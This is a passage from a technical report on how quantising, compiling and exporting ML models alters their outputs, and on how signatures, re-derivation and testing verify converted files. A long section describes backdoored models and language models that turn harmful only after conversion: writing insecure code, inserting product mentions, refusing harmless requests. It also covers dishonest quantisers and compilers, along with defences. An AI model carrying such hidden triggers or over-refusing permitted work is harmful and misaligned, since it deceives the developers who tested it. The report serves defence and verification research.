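| ResNet-50, TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0, ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy test would immediately reveal the problem with the EfficientNet conversions, but it would barely detect the changes in ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet-50. That version corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, so it classified only 12 fewer of the 7,854 pictures correctly. Roughly another hundred pictures changed from one wrong label to another. In a typical change in LiteRT's version, PyTorch labelled a picture a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel. The converted model labelled it a cocker spaniel, with a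 probability of 0.16 against 0.12 for golden retriever.

The choice of calibration images affected the outputs about as much as the conversion itself. Rane built the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 twice with the same settings but two different sets of 256 images, and the two builds' predictions differed on 3.44 per cent of the test set. Repeating an INT8 conversion therefore requires the calibration inputs as well as the checkpoint and settings.

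Rane proposes a quick test based on the gap between the top two categories. From a pool of 2,000 pictures, the tester picks the 200 with the smallest gaps in the original model and checks whether the converted model changes any of those answers. LiteRT's INT8 version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of the 200, compared with 10 of 200 random pictures. The test detected all 40 image conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of answers, and flagged none of the strict FP32 conversions.

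Testing with random pictures detected 38 of the 40, so the advantage for images was small. The test also flags every INT8 conversion in the table, so a developer who has chosen INT8 still has to judge how much change is acceptable. It is poor at detecting deliberate tampering, because a hidden trigger can be designed not to change the model's output on ordinary pictures, including those with small gaps.

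### One INT8 file on several processors

Running the same INT8 file on different hardware can also change the model's answers. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one quantised ONNX file of ResNet-50, with its scales already stored, on pairs of processors. In FP32, every pair gave the same top answer on all 1,000 pictures. In INT8, two ARM processors that used the same integer kernel also agreed on all 1,000. Pairs with different kernels agreed on between 958 and 965, whether the pair was two CPUs or a CPU and a GPU running TensorRT.

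The integer sums are exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The differences arise afterwards, when the kernel multiplies each sum by a scale and rounds the result to eight bits. If one kernel gets 12.4999 and another gets 12.5001, they store 12 and 13, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 1 in the next layer's input.

Shin tried to remove the disagreement by restricting the scales to powers of two, which had worked for two kernels on a single GPU in another researcher's experiment. Between an Intel processor and a Raspberry Pi, however, agreement fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded. The finding that a shared kernel gives identical answers comes from only one pair of processors, but different kernels disagreed in all four pairs that Shin tested with fixed scales.

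Some chips don't use the developer's scales. Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator ran the file without an error but didn't use the scales, and accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The same kind of file failed to compile for a DEEPX chip. Both chips worked once their manufacturers' own software did the quantisation. When the manufacturer's software does this, a developer's signature on an INT8 file doesn't cover the numbers that the chip uses, even if the manufacturer started from the right checkpoint.

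### Ternary models and the bf16 cast

The effects of conversion are unusually easy to see in "ternary" language models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, because a researcher can count the weights that change. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) studies three families of these models, which are Falcon-E from the Technology Innovation Institute, BitCPM from OpenBMB and Microsoft's BitNet 2B-4T.

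Training can't gradually adjust a weight that has only three possible values, so the training software keeps a more precise number, called a latent, for each weight. It turns each latent into a code by comparing it with a threshold, which is half the average magnitude of the latents in the same array (or the same row, for BitCPM). A latent above the threshold becomes +1, one below the negative of the threshold becomes −1, and anything in between becomes 0. The finished model multiplies each code by the average magnitude.

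Suppose the average magnitude is 0.020056, so the threshold is 0.010028. A latent starts at 0.010010, just below the threshold, so its code is 0. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) raises it to 0.010034, and the code becomes +1. The developers' documented export then converts the latents to bf16, which can store 0.010010 and 0.010071 but nothing in between. The new latent is closer to 0.010010, so the conversion rounds it back to its starting value and its code returns to 0.

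The rounding moves the latent by only 0.000024, but the weight in the finished model changes from 0.020056 to 0, a change over 800 times as large. In an ordinary FP32 or bf16 model, a small rounding error in a weight stays small.

Exporters can also produce a wrong code when they calculate in bf16. The Falcon-E and BitCPM exporters divide each latent by the average magnitude and round the result to the nearest whole number. A result of 0.501 should round to 1, but bf16 stores it as exactly 0.5, and PyTorch rounds ties to the nearest even number, which is 0.

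### Reproducible but unfaithful exports

Some published ternary models contain these differences. Sahai and colleagues found seven releases for which both the latents and the finished codes were available. They recalculated the codes in FP32, as the training software does, and compared them with the published ones.

| Release | Codes that differ |
|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B-Base | 1.774% |
| Falcon-E-1B-Instruct | 1.665% |
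| Falcon-E-3B-Base | 1.079% |
| Falcon-E-3B-Instruct | 0.964% |
| BitCPM-CANN-0.5B | 1.672% |
| BitCPM-CANN-3B | 0.831% |
| BitNet b1.58 2B-4T | 1.530% |

About 28 million codes differ in Falcon-E-1B-Base alone. Every difference in the Falcon-E and BitCPM releases replaces a +1 or −1 with 0. Ties at exactly 0.5 account for more than 93 per cent of these differences in the three releases for which the researchers report a share. BitNet's differences go in both directions, and none of the bf16 calculations the researchers tried reproduced them.

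The two Falcon-E Base models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text with the published codes than with the recalculated ones, and BitNet was slightly better. The two Instruct models showed no detectable difference.

When Sahai and colleagues ran the unmodified Falcon-E exporter on the four sets of published latents, it reproduced all four releases byte for byte. A verifier who repeated the export would therefore get matching hashes, which is strong evidence that each release came from those latents. But the verifier could not tell from the hashes that about 1 to 2 per cent of the codes differ from the ones the training software would use, so the released model is not exactly the one the developer trained and tested.

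### What the export did to fine-tuned models

To see whether the lost codes affect performance, Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 512 problems before and after the documented export. Accuracy on the "strict" score, which counts an answer only if the correct number follows the marker used in the training examples, fell from 58.79 per cent (301 correct answers) to 0.78 per cent (4 correct answers).

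Fine-tuning changed about 4 million codes from 0 to +1 or −1, and 91 per cent of the corresponding latents ended within a quarter of a bf16 step of the threshold. Converting the latents to bf16 reversed 96.3 per cent of the changes.

The strict score overstates the damage from the export. The share of answers in the expected format fell from 97.1 to 21.7 per cent. When the researchers took the last number in each answer, accuracy fell from 58.79 to 47.07 per cent. The exported model still scored 23 percentage points higher than the model before fine-tuning, so it kept about two thirds of the improvement. The scoring method mattered even more for BitNet, whose strict accuracy fell from 58.40 to 30.86 per cent after the latents passed through bf16, while its last-number accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points.

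The loss also depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the latents. The researchers chose a very low rate to study latents near the threshold, and they don't present it as typical. At the rate in Falcon-E's documentation, which is 160 times higher, the export reversed only 0.6 per cent of the added codes. Strict accuracy was 15.82 per cent before the export and 16.21 per cent after, a difference well within the margin of error.

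That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Two other Falcon-E runs are more informative. At twice the original low rate, which gave the best predictions on the development problems before export, the exported model scored 6.25 points higher than the original. At the original rate but with four times as many training steps, the researchers detected no difference. However, the strict loss at the original low-rate settings recurred in three further training runs for each of the three models, and on 607 problems that the researchers had set aside.

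They also tested two remedies. One skips the documented export and writes the codes from training directly into the finished file. The other keeps the developers' export tool but first adjusts some of the bf16 latents so that the tool produces the right codes. For Falcon-E-1B-Base, this moved 1.9 per cent of the latents by one or two bf16 steps. With either remedy, that model's measured strict accuracy was the same before and after export, although the margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.7 points. In the other two models, both remedies also met the researchers' criterion of ruling out a loss of more than 4 points.

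The remedies have different consequences for a training record. Nudging the latents changes the file that goes into the exporter, so the developer would need to sign both the original and adjusted files and record how the adjustment was made. Writing the codes directly avoids the extra file, but the developer should save the codes during training. When the researchers recalculated Falcon-E-1B-Base's codes on a CPU from the same FP32 latents, 427 of about 1.6 billion differed from those produced on the GPU. That is far too few to explain the loss of accuracy, but even a single difference would change the file's hash.

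A verifier with the saved codes can compare them with the exported ones in seconds, without running the model. Matching codes don't guarantee identical answers, because the exported model rounds its scales and other parameters differently from the original. Even when the codes matched, the two models gave identical answers to only some of the 512 problems.

### When small differences accumulate

A robot's next input depends on its last action, which isn't true of a classifier. In *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior*, Islam (2026) exported SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and tested it in simulation on two sets of ten tasks, called Spatial and Object, with ten attempts at each task.

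| Version | Spatial tasks completed | Object tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 70% | 88% |
| ONNX, instructions up to 16 tokens | 41% | 89% |
| ONNX, instructions up to 24 tokens | 75% | 90% |
| ONNX, instructions up to 32 tokens | 71% | 87% |

By default, the export tool fixed instruction length at 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut off the rest. Five of the Spatial tasks had longer instructions. On those five, the PyTorch model succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, the 16-token export in 3, and an export with the length set to 24 tokens in 36. On the other five Spatial tasks, the 16-token export did no worse than the PyTorch model. This is convincing evidence that cutting off the instructions caused most of the loss, although Islam tested only one model on one GPU. Comparing weights would not have revealed the problem, nor would testing only short instructions.

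Similar outputs did not ensure similar behaviour either. In an early version of the experiment, the software that passed instructions to the exported model prepared them incorrectly. The robot completed none of its tasks, even though its commands at each step were still close to PyTorch's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional).

Islam also requested FP16 and INT8 versions from the export tool. The two files had the same hashes and both contained FP32 weights, because the tool ignored the precision setting for this kind of export. In speed tests, the "INT8" file appeared faster, with 99 per cent of calls finishing within 532 milliseconds, compared with 601 for the "FP16" file. Since the files were identical, quantisation can't have caused the difference. A training record that took the precision from the export command would have been wrong,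 and comparing the hashes was enough to show this.

### Error budgets in aviation

Engineers who build aircraft systems need to decide before a test how much a converted model may differ from the original. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by researchers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, derives this limit from the requirements the trained model already meets. It defines a conversion as preserving semantics if the converted model follows the original's formal description and still meets every accuracy requirement the original met. This demands more than checking a few answers, but it is looser than Chen and colleagues' semantic equivalence because the outputs may differ.

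In one of the researchers' examples, a model estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error must not exceed 0.07, and after training it is 0.053. If no output changes by more than 0.017 during conversion, the converted model's average error can't exceed 0.07. The researchers repeat this calculation for each accuracy measure and use the smallest limit, which is 0.008 for this model. An engineer can then check the converted model against the original's outputs without knowing the correct answers.

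| Version of the weight estimator | Largest difference from the original | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| bf16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

A version that exceeds the limit might still meet the accuracy requirements, because the calculation assumes the worst case. For a second model, which estimates loads on the aircraft, the limit was 0.015. The results list bf16 and 14-bit integers as failures for this model too, although the printed differences of about 0.01 are within the limit. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

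The limits hold only for the inputs the researchers tested, which numbered 4,288 for the weight estimator. The researchers suggest that future work could prove a bound or estimate the probability of exceeding it. Their definition also covers overall accuracy but not individual answers, so ONNX Runtime's INT8 version of ResNet-50 could pass an accuracy requirement with a small margin even though 4 per cent of its answers had changed.

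The researchers also set out how much detail a model's description needs if someone is to reproduce its outputs more closely:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formula for each operation |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result doesn't fit |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh |
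| SL3 | The processor instructions, the storage of intermediate results and the rounding |

Two models that match at SL3 give identical outputs. The one-bit difference in the folded batch-normalisation bias arose at this level. The researchers place ONNX at about SL0, with some details missing. Critical Software, an engineering company, has worked on narrowing the gap. Its method uses two formal specifications of each operator, one for the mathematics and one for the implementation, and a proof that the implementation follows the mathematics.

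The researchers wrote their method for ED-324, a planned standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that stop learning before deployment, and will exclude systems whose failure would have the most serious consequences. It will also leave out information security, so manufacturers will need other rules for deliberate tampering.

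## Models built to behave differently after conversion

When conversion changes a model's answers, the change is usually accidental, but an attacker can plan for it. Chen and colleagues studied a scenario in which an attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads it, measures its accuracy, scans it for tampering and finds nothing wrong. The developer then compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler. The compiled model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a particular small pattern.

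Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the pattern that activates it a trigger. This backdoor works only after conversion, whereas most already work in the original model, where a scan may find them.

### How a rounding difference can act as a switch

A compiler that hasn't been tampered with changes a model's scores far too little to affect most answers. But many layers end by setting negative numbers to zero, so a tiny rounding difference can change whether a number close to zero is kept or set to zero.

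In the batch-normalisation example, at x = 1, the original two layers gave 1.2600001 in 32-bit arithmetic and the folded layer gave 1.26. If the next step subtracts 1.26 and sets negative results to zero, the original model passes on about 0.0000001 and the folded one passes on zero. Later layers can magnify that difference until the two versions give different answers.

Chen and colleagues adjusted their models so that a switch of this kind turns on only when the compiled version receives a picture with the trigger. The attacker has to know in advance how the compiler will round, but can find out by running it, since the main compilers are public.

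Comparing the file's weights with the signed checkpoint doesn't expose the attack. The weights match because the attacker built the backdoor into the checkpoint itself, and the file contains only ordinary numbers and no extra code.

### Results with three compilers

The researchers attacked six image classifiers and compiled each with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. They then added the trigger, a small patch in the top left corner, to the test images and counted how many the model classified into the attacker's chosen category.

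| Models | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Two with 10 categories | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| Two with 100 categories | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Two with 200 categories | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The figures before compilation are close to chance. With ten categories, for example, about a tenth of the test pictures belong to the attacker's category anyway.

The original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.91 per cent of pictures without the trigger, about the same rate as for models without a backdoor. A developer who compared the two only on such pictures would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

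Four backdoor detectors also gave the original models scores similar to those of clean models, although they flagged a conventional backdoor included for comparison. The researchers ran the detectors only before compilation. Some detectors need information that a compiled model no longer provides, but one of the four, STRIP, needs only the model's outputs. The experiment doesn't show whether STRIP would have caught the compiled versions.

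Testing with a different compiler may not reveal the backdoor either. The researchers built one model whose backdoor worked 99.8 per cent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU and stayed at chance level in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. Other backdoors also worked with compilers the attacker hadn't prepared for, though not reliably.

The attack also worked every time in a TensorRT test on one small classifier. This doesn't show how often the backdoor would survive a rebuild, because a second build may select different tactics and round differently.

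An attacker can exploit rounding even without converting the model. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, built models that classify a chosen picture differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. The GPUs add numbers in different orders, so a calculation whose exact result is 1 gave about 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. In FP32, the attack succeeded in at least 94 per cent of attempts for every pair of GPUs except one pair that gave bit-identical results for one of the models.

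This attack is narrower than the compiler attack because it affects only pictures that the attacker chose in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four of them. But a developer can test the exact file that goes into service, confirmed by a matching hash, and still miss the backdoor by testing on a GPU where it doesn't activate.

### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also searched for triggers in models they had not altered. They used PyTorch's compiler on a GPU to compile 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2025, including models from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

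The researchers took ordinary photographs and adjusted each one until the original model's top two scores were almost tied, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different category. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, and kept going as long as the answer still changed at least 80 per cent of the time. They treated the remaining pixels as a trigger, and found triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

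Every classifier has inputs on the border between two categories, and a rounding difference can push some of them across, so this result is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those models. It also doesn't mean that 31 per cent of models, or of answers, go wrong in normal use, because the researchers constructed the near-ties deliberately. Compilation without tampering hardly ever changed an answer on their ordinary test pictures. The other 69 models may also have such inputs that the search missed.

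Natural triggers are also less useful to an attacker than planted ones. They are large, and in one example every pixel had to stay fixed except the 25,373 that the search could randomise. The attacker probably can't choose the model's answer freely either, since the rounding only has to tip the model from one nearly tied category to the other.

### Attacks that quantisation activates

Quantisation gives an attacker more scope than compilation because it changes the weights much more. It also turns an enormous number of different full-precision models into the same quantised one. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. Some of those full-precision models may behave quite differently from the quantised version they share, so an attacker can look for a well-behaved model that becomes harmful when quantised.

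*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works for language models. The attacks need no trigger in the input, because quantising the model activates them. They targeted three simple quantisation methods that users often apply themselves, one with eight bits per weight and two with four.

A follow-up paper, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack on the more elaborate quantisation used in GGUF files, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. Volunteers often quantise models into this format and upload the results for others, and an honest volunteer can unknowingly distribute a harmful file.

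The table shows some of the largest effects for each behaviour. "Secure code" is the share of programs in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability.

| Study and model | Behaviour | Full precision | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, StarCoder 3B | Secure code | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| 2024, Gemma 2B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| 2024, Gemma 2B | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 39.1% |
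| 2025, Llama 3.1 8B | Secure code | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2025, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.9% | 85.9% |
| 2025, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals of harmless requests | 1.6% | 31.7% |

In full precision, the attacked StarCoder model wrote secure code more often than the unaltered model, which did so 70.5 per cent of the time. A developer comparing the two might choose the attacked model because it looked safer.

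For each behaviour, one attacked Llama model worked against nine GGUF variants at once. More bits gave little protection, and only 30.8 per cent of the code generated by the six-bit version was secure.

Developers often customise a language model with an adapter, a small file of changes that the software adds to the original weights. An attacker may need to supply only the adapter, leaving the main model unchanged. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that respond to the rounding errors in an untampered, quantised base model. With the full-precision base, one built for content moderation labelled 7.3 per cent of requests about a prohibited subject as safe, the same as a harmless adapter. With a common four-bit version, the figure rose to 70.7 per cent, while the harmless adapter's was 7.7 per cent.

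The attacker doesn't have to know which quantisation software the victim will use. In six tests with four-bit tools that Li and colleagues had not used to build their adapters, the attack succeeded 40 to 78 per cent of the time. With an eight-bit tool, it succeeded only 12 to 16 per cent of the time. A valid signature on the base model doesn't protect against this attack, because the base model is genuine.

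### Dishonest converters

In all these attacks, the converter does its job correctly. A dishonest converter can instead put a backdoor into an honest model.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an altered quantisation tool that plants a backdoor in the model it converts. QURA rounds some weights to the further of the two neighbouring permitted values, instead of the nearest, so that the model responds to a trigger. It needs only the model and the small set of calibration inputs that users normally supply. On one image classifier, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by only 0.8 per cent.

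To identify such a tool, a verifier has to repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool the converter claims to have used. Finding weights that weren't rounded to the nearest value isn't enough, because some legitimate quantisation methods also round this way, which can reduce the error in a layer's output.

An attacker who controls the compiler can alter a model in even more ways, because they can add operations as well as change weights. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered Apache TVM to insert a trigger detector into the models it compiled. When the detector found the trigger, the model returned the attacker's chosen answer. The attack always succeeded and had no effect on inputs without the trigger.

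Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss ImpNet's image and text triggers. The image trigger is a pattern of 300 yes-or-no choices, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, far too many to search. The text trigger has only about five million possibilities under the paper's assumptions, but it didn't occur once in Wikipedia.

Inspecting the compiled file is difficult too. In a decompiled language model, the detector added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. The researchers found it because they knew what to look for.

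Auditing the compiler's source code line by line could expose ImpNet, provided the developer also builds the compiler from that source. It would not expose the attack by Simin Chen's group, which uses the official compiler as intended.

### What a signature and a rebuild would reveal

Liu and Tsai separate these threats by what a verifier would learn from re-derivation, which means repeating a conversion independently and comparing the hash of the result with that of the published file. Adding signatures to their comparison gives three cases:

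| Case | Would a valid signature reveal it? | Would re-derivation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious source, honest conversion | No, because the attacker can sign the source | No, because an honest conversion reproduces the harmful file |
| Honest source, malicious conversion | No, because the converter can sign the altered file | Yes, if the verifier's converter is trustworthy and an honest conversion has only one possible result |
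| Malicious settings or calibration data | No, because the converter can sign the result | No, because the same inputs produce the same file |

If the source is malicious, a matching hash still shows that the deployed file came from the signed checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint is safe to convert. The signature identifies who released the checkpoint, so investigators will know whom to ask if the problem is discovered later.

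Re-derivation is most useful against a malicious conversion. If honest conversions always produce the same file, any mismatch means someone changed the file or misreported how they made it. If honest conversions vary, as with TensorRT engines, a mismatch may be innocent, and an attacker may be able to hide small edits within the normal variation. The verifier must also get the converter from a trusted source, because two people who run the same compromised copy of a quantisation tool could produce matching files with the same backdoor.

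Malicious settings are harder to judge because they can look like ordinary mistakes. In Islam's robot experiment, the robot rarely completed the affected tasks after an export setting cut off long instructions. Someone could choose such a setting on purpose, and a verifier who repeated the export with it would get a perfect match. Calibration data raises the same problem. Liu and Tsai point out that a signed record can show which calibration file the converter used, but not that the file was a reasonable choice. A reviewer has to examine the settings and data separately, or convert the model again with independently chosen settings and data and compare the behaviour.

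### Testing the converted model

Signatures and re-derivation cannot detect a malicious source, so the developer also has to test the model that will actually run. The 2024 study by Egashira and colleagues recommends that users evaluate quantised models before deployment, and that model-sharing sites check how full-precision models behave once quantised.

This should work well against attacks that affect most inputs. If a model mentions McDonald's in 74.7 per cent of its answers, the chance that none of its answers to ten independent test questions mentions it is about one in a million. But the tests must measure the behaviour that the attack changes. The quantised StarCoder model solved 19.8 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test, almost the same as the unaltered model's 20.2 per cent, although nearly all its code in the security test was vulnerable.

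Testing is much weaker when the backdoor needs a trigger, because the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. A developer can run both the original and converted models on a sample of real inputs and investigate any disagreement. This could catch a backdoor in use if the sample included an attack, but running both models loses much of the efficiency gained from conversion. Clifford and colleagues suggest running the compiled model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input to disrupt the trigger. This doubles the computation, and they expect that attackers could design triggers that still work despite the noise.

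The test conditions also have to match the deployment. Li and colleagues propose testing each adapter with both the full-precision base and the exact quantised base that the developer will use. The developer compares both sets of decisions with the correct answers, looks for new errors in each group of inputs, and repeats the test whenever the quantisation settings change. The attacks on particular compilers and GPUs are a reason to also repeat it when the compiler or hardware changes. The test can miss an attack on a type of input that the developer didn't include.

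### Removing a backdoor

Developers can also try to disrupt a possible backdoor before deployment. One simple defence adds random noise to the weights before quantising them, so that some round differently from how the attacker intended. The 2024 study tested this on Phi-2, a small language model, with eight-bit quantisation:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Secure code, quantised model | Programming problems solved, quantised model |
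|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 removed the attack without harming the model's programming ability, but ten times as much noise ruined that ability. *Mind the Gap* found that the best amount depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 reduced performance. A developer who doesn't know what attack to look for has no direct way to tell how much noise is enough.

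Noise also fails against some newer attacks. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested an attack that plants a few unusually large weights. These stretch the scale they share with neighbouring weights, so the neighbours round to zero even after a little noise is added. The attack succeeded 68.2 per cent of the time without a defence, 58.7 per cent with noise, and 69.4 per cent with QuantGuard, a defence that changes how the weights round.

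ReQOR, the researchers' own defence, measures how quantisation changes each layer's output on harmless prompts. It then adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result where the changes are largest. A compact version reduced the attack's success rate to 6.9 per cent and a larger one to 0.3 per cent. In a separate memory test, the compact version increased the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the larger one increased it to 4.90 GiB, about half the full-precision size.

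ReQOR is promising but incomplete. One attack from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which makes the quantised model refuse harmless requests, still succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time on one model against the larger version of ReQOR. Seo and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the defence and design a backdoor that barely shows on harmless prompts. Because ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, it would restore any backdoor that already works in that model.

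Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning a model before compiling it as a defence against compiler-triggered backdoors. On three classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 100 per cent to 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8 per cent, still above the chance levels of roughly 10, 10 and 1 per cent. Natural triggers also remained. They also considered formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a compiler's changes. The existing tool they examined detects logical errors, so it would not flag a correct change that alters only rounding.

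Noise and fine-tuning also complicate the link to the training record, because they change the weights before conversion. A developer who adds noise should record the exact noise values, or the program and random seed that produced them, so that a verifier can repeat the step. Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, which needs its own signed record. ReQOR does not change the quantised weights but adds a second file, which the developer must also sign.

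## A census of published quantised models and attempts to rebuild them

Re-derivation exposes a dishonest converter only if an outsider can repeat the conversion and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai measured how often this is possible for GGUF language models by examining 198 popular repositories on Hugging Face and then trying to rebuild a few of the files. They did not study ONNX or TensorRT, so their percentages don't describe those formats.

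### What a GGUF file contains

The developers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, introduced the GGUF format in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' catalogue of file formats. A GGUF file begins with metadata about the model, then describes each array, then stores the arrays themselves. The metadata includes the model's vocabulary and often a chat template, which defines how a program should lay out a conversation before passing it to the model.

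A GGUF file names the model's architecture, such as "llama", but unlike an ONNX file, it has no computation graph. The program that runs the model supplies the operations from its own code. A hash of the file therefore covers the weights and settings but not the operations.

The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lists standard metadata entries for the web address of the source model, its parent models and the person who quantised it, but none for a hash of the source weights, the converter's release, the compiler or the processor. Publishers could record these details without a new version of the format, because they may add their own entries.

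### Choosing a scale for each block

Most GGUF files store weights as integers with shared scales, as INT8 models do. The converter splits each array into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

Take a block of four weights and codes from −7 to 7:

| Original weight | Code | With scale 0.1 | With scale 0.1008 | With scale 0.1041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1008 | 0.1041 |
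| 0.32 | 3 | 0.3000 | 0.3024 | 0.3123 |
| −0.19 | −2 | −0.2000 | −0.2016 | −0.2082 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7000 | 0.7056 | 0.7287 |

A scale of 0.1 reproduces the largest weight exactly, but a scale of 0.1008 gives a lower total squared error, 0.00056 instead of 0.00060. Many GGUF formats use a scale search, which tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. Q4_K, the main four-bit format, does this for blocks of 32 weights and also stores an offset for each block.

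If a weight is wrong by e and the layer multiplies it by an input x, the output is wrong by ex, so weights that are usually multiplied by large inputs need more accuracy. To find these weights, a publisher can run the full-precision model on a sample text and add up the squares of the inputs that each weight is multiplied by. llama.cpp's documentation calls the resulting file an importance matrix, or imatrix. The quantiser then multiplies each weight's squared error by its importance before adding the errors up.

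If the second weight in the example is ten times as important as the others, the best scale becomes 0.1041. The error in that weight falls from 0.0176 to 0.0077, while the error in the largest weight grows. A verifier therefore needs the imatrix, just as it needs the calibration images for an INT8 model.

### One rounding instead of two

The scale search can also give a different result if the processor multiplies and adds in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. The same is true of the folded batch-normalisation bias.

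Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate instructions, the computer rounds this to 5.61 and gets 0.01. With a fused instruction, it gets 0.0088.

If this expression is the error for scale B, and scale A has an error of 0.009, the first computer chooses A and the second chooses B. The different scale slightly changes the weights in the block, and a weight near the boundary between two codes may also get a different code.

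Whether these operations are fused depends on the compiler, and the publisher usually doesn't notice. The clang compiler fuses them by default for arm64 processors, which include those in recent Apple computers. A basic x86-64 build doesn't, because not all x86-64 processors have the instruction. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* reports the same problem in an audio codec, whose output changed when version 14 of Apple's clang turned fusion on by default. It proposes turning fusion off or building the program for x86.

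Liu and Tsai tested the effect on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They quantised one full-precision file into four formats on an Apple arm64 computer and an x86 computer running Linux. On a single machine, each build of llama.cpp produced the same bytes in all ten runs. Between the machines, the default builds produced different bytes for every format except Q8_0, an eight-bit format that has no scale search. All four formats matched between the machines when fusion was off.

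All the differing bytes were in the weights, so cleaning up the metadata would not have made the files match. The share of differing bytes grew with model size, from 1.5 to 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Turning fusion off had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent. The increase of 0.006 is close to its standard error of 0.005, so it may be due to chance. Liu and Tsai tested only one model, format and text, but their result agrees with a finding by the contributor who first proposed the setting for llama.cpp. The proposal was still open in September 2026, so publishers who want repeatable files have to turn fusion off themselves.

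### What 198 repositories disclosed

For the census, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferably in Q4_K_M, a common mixture of formats based on Q4_K. They downloaded only the first 8 to 16 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read its metadata.

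In the census, the Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit. A repository could count towards it only if it disclosed the source weights, the quantiser's version, any imatrix and the build environment.

| What the researchers looked for | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0 |
| A record of the build environment | 0 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
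| Obtainable source weights and calibration data | 148 |
| The same, with the full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |

The rate was therefore 0 of 198. It stayed at zero when the researchers left out speech, image and other specialised models, which reduced the sample to 165.

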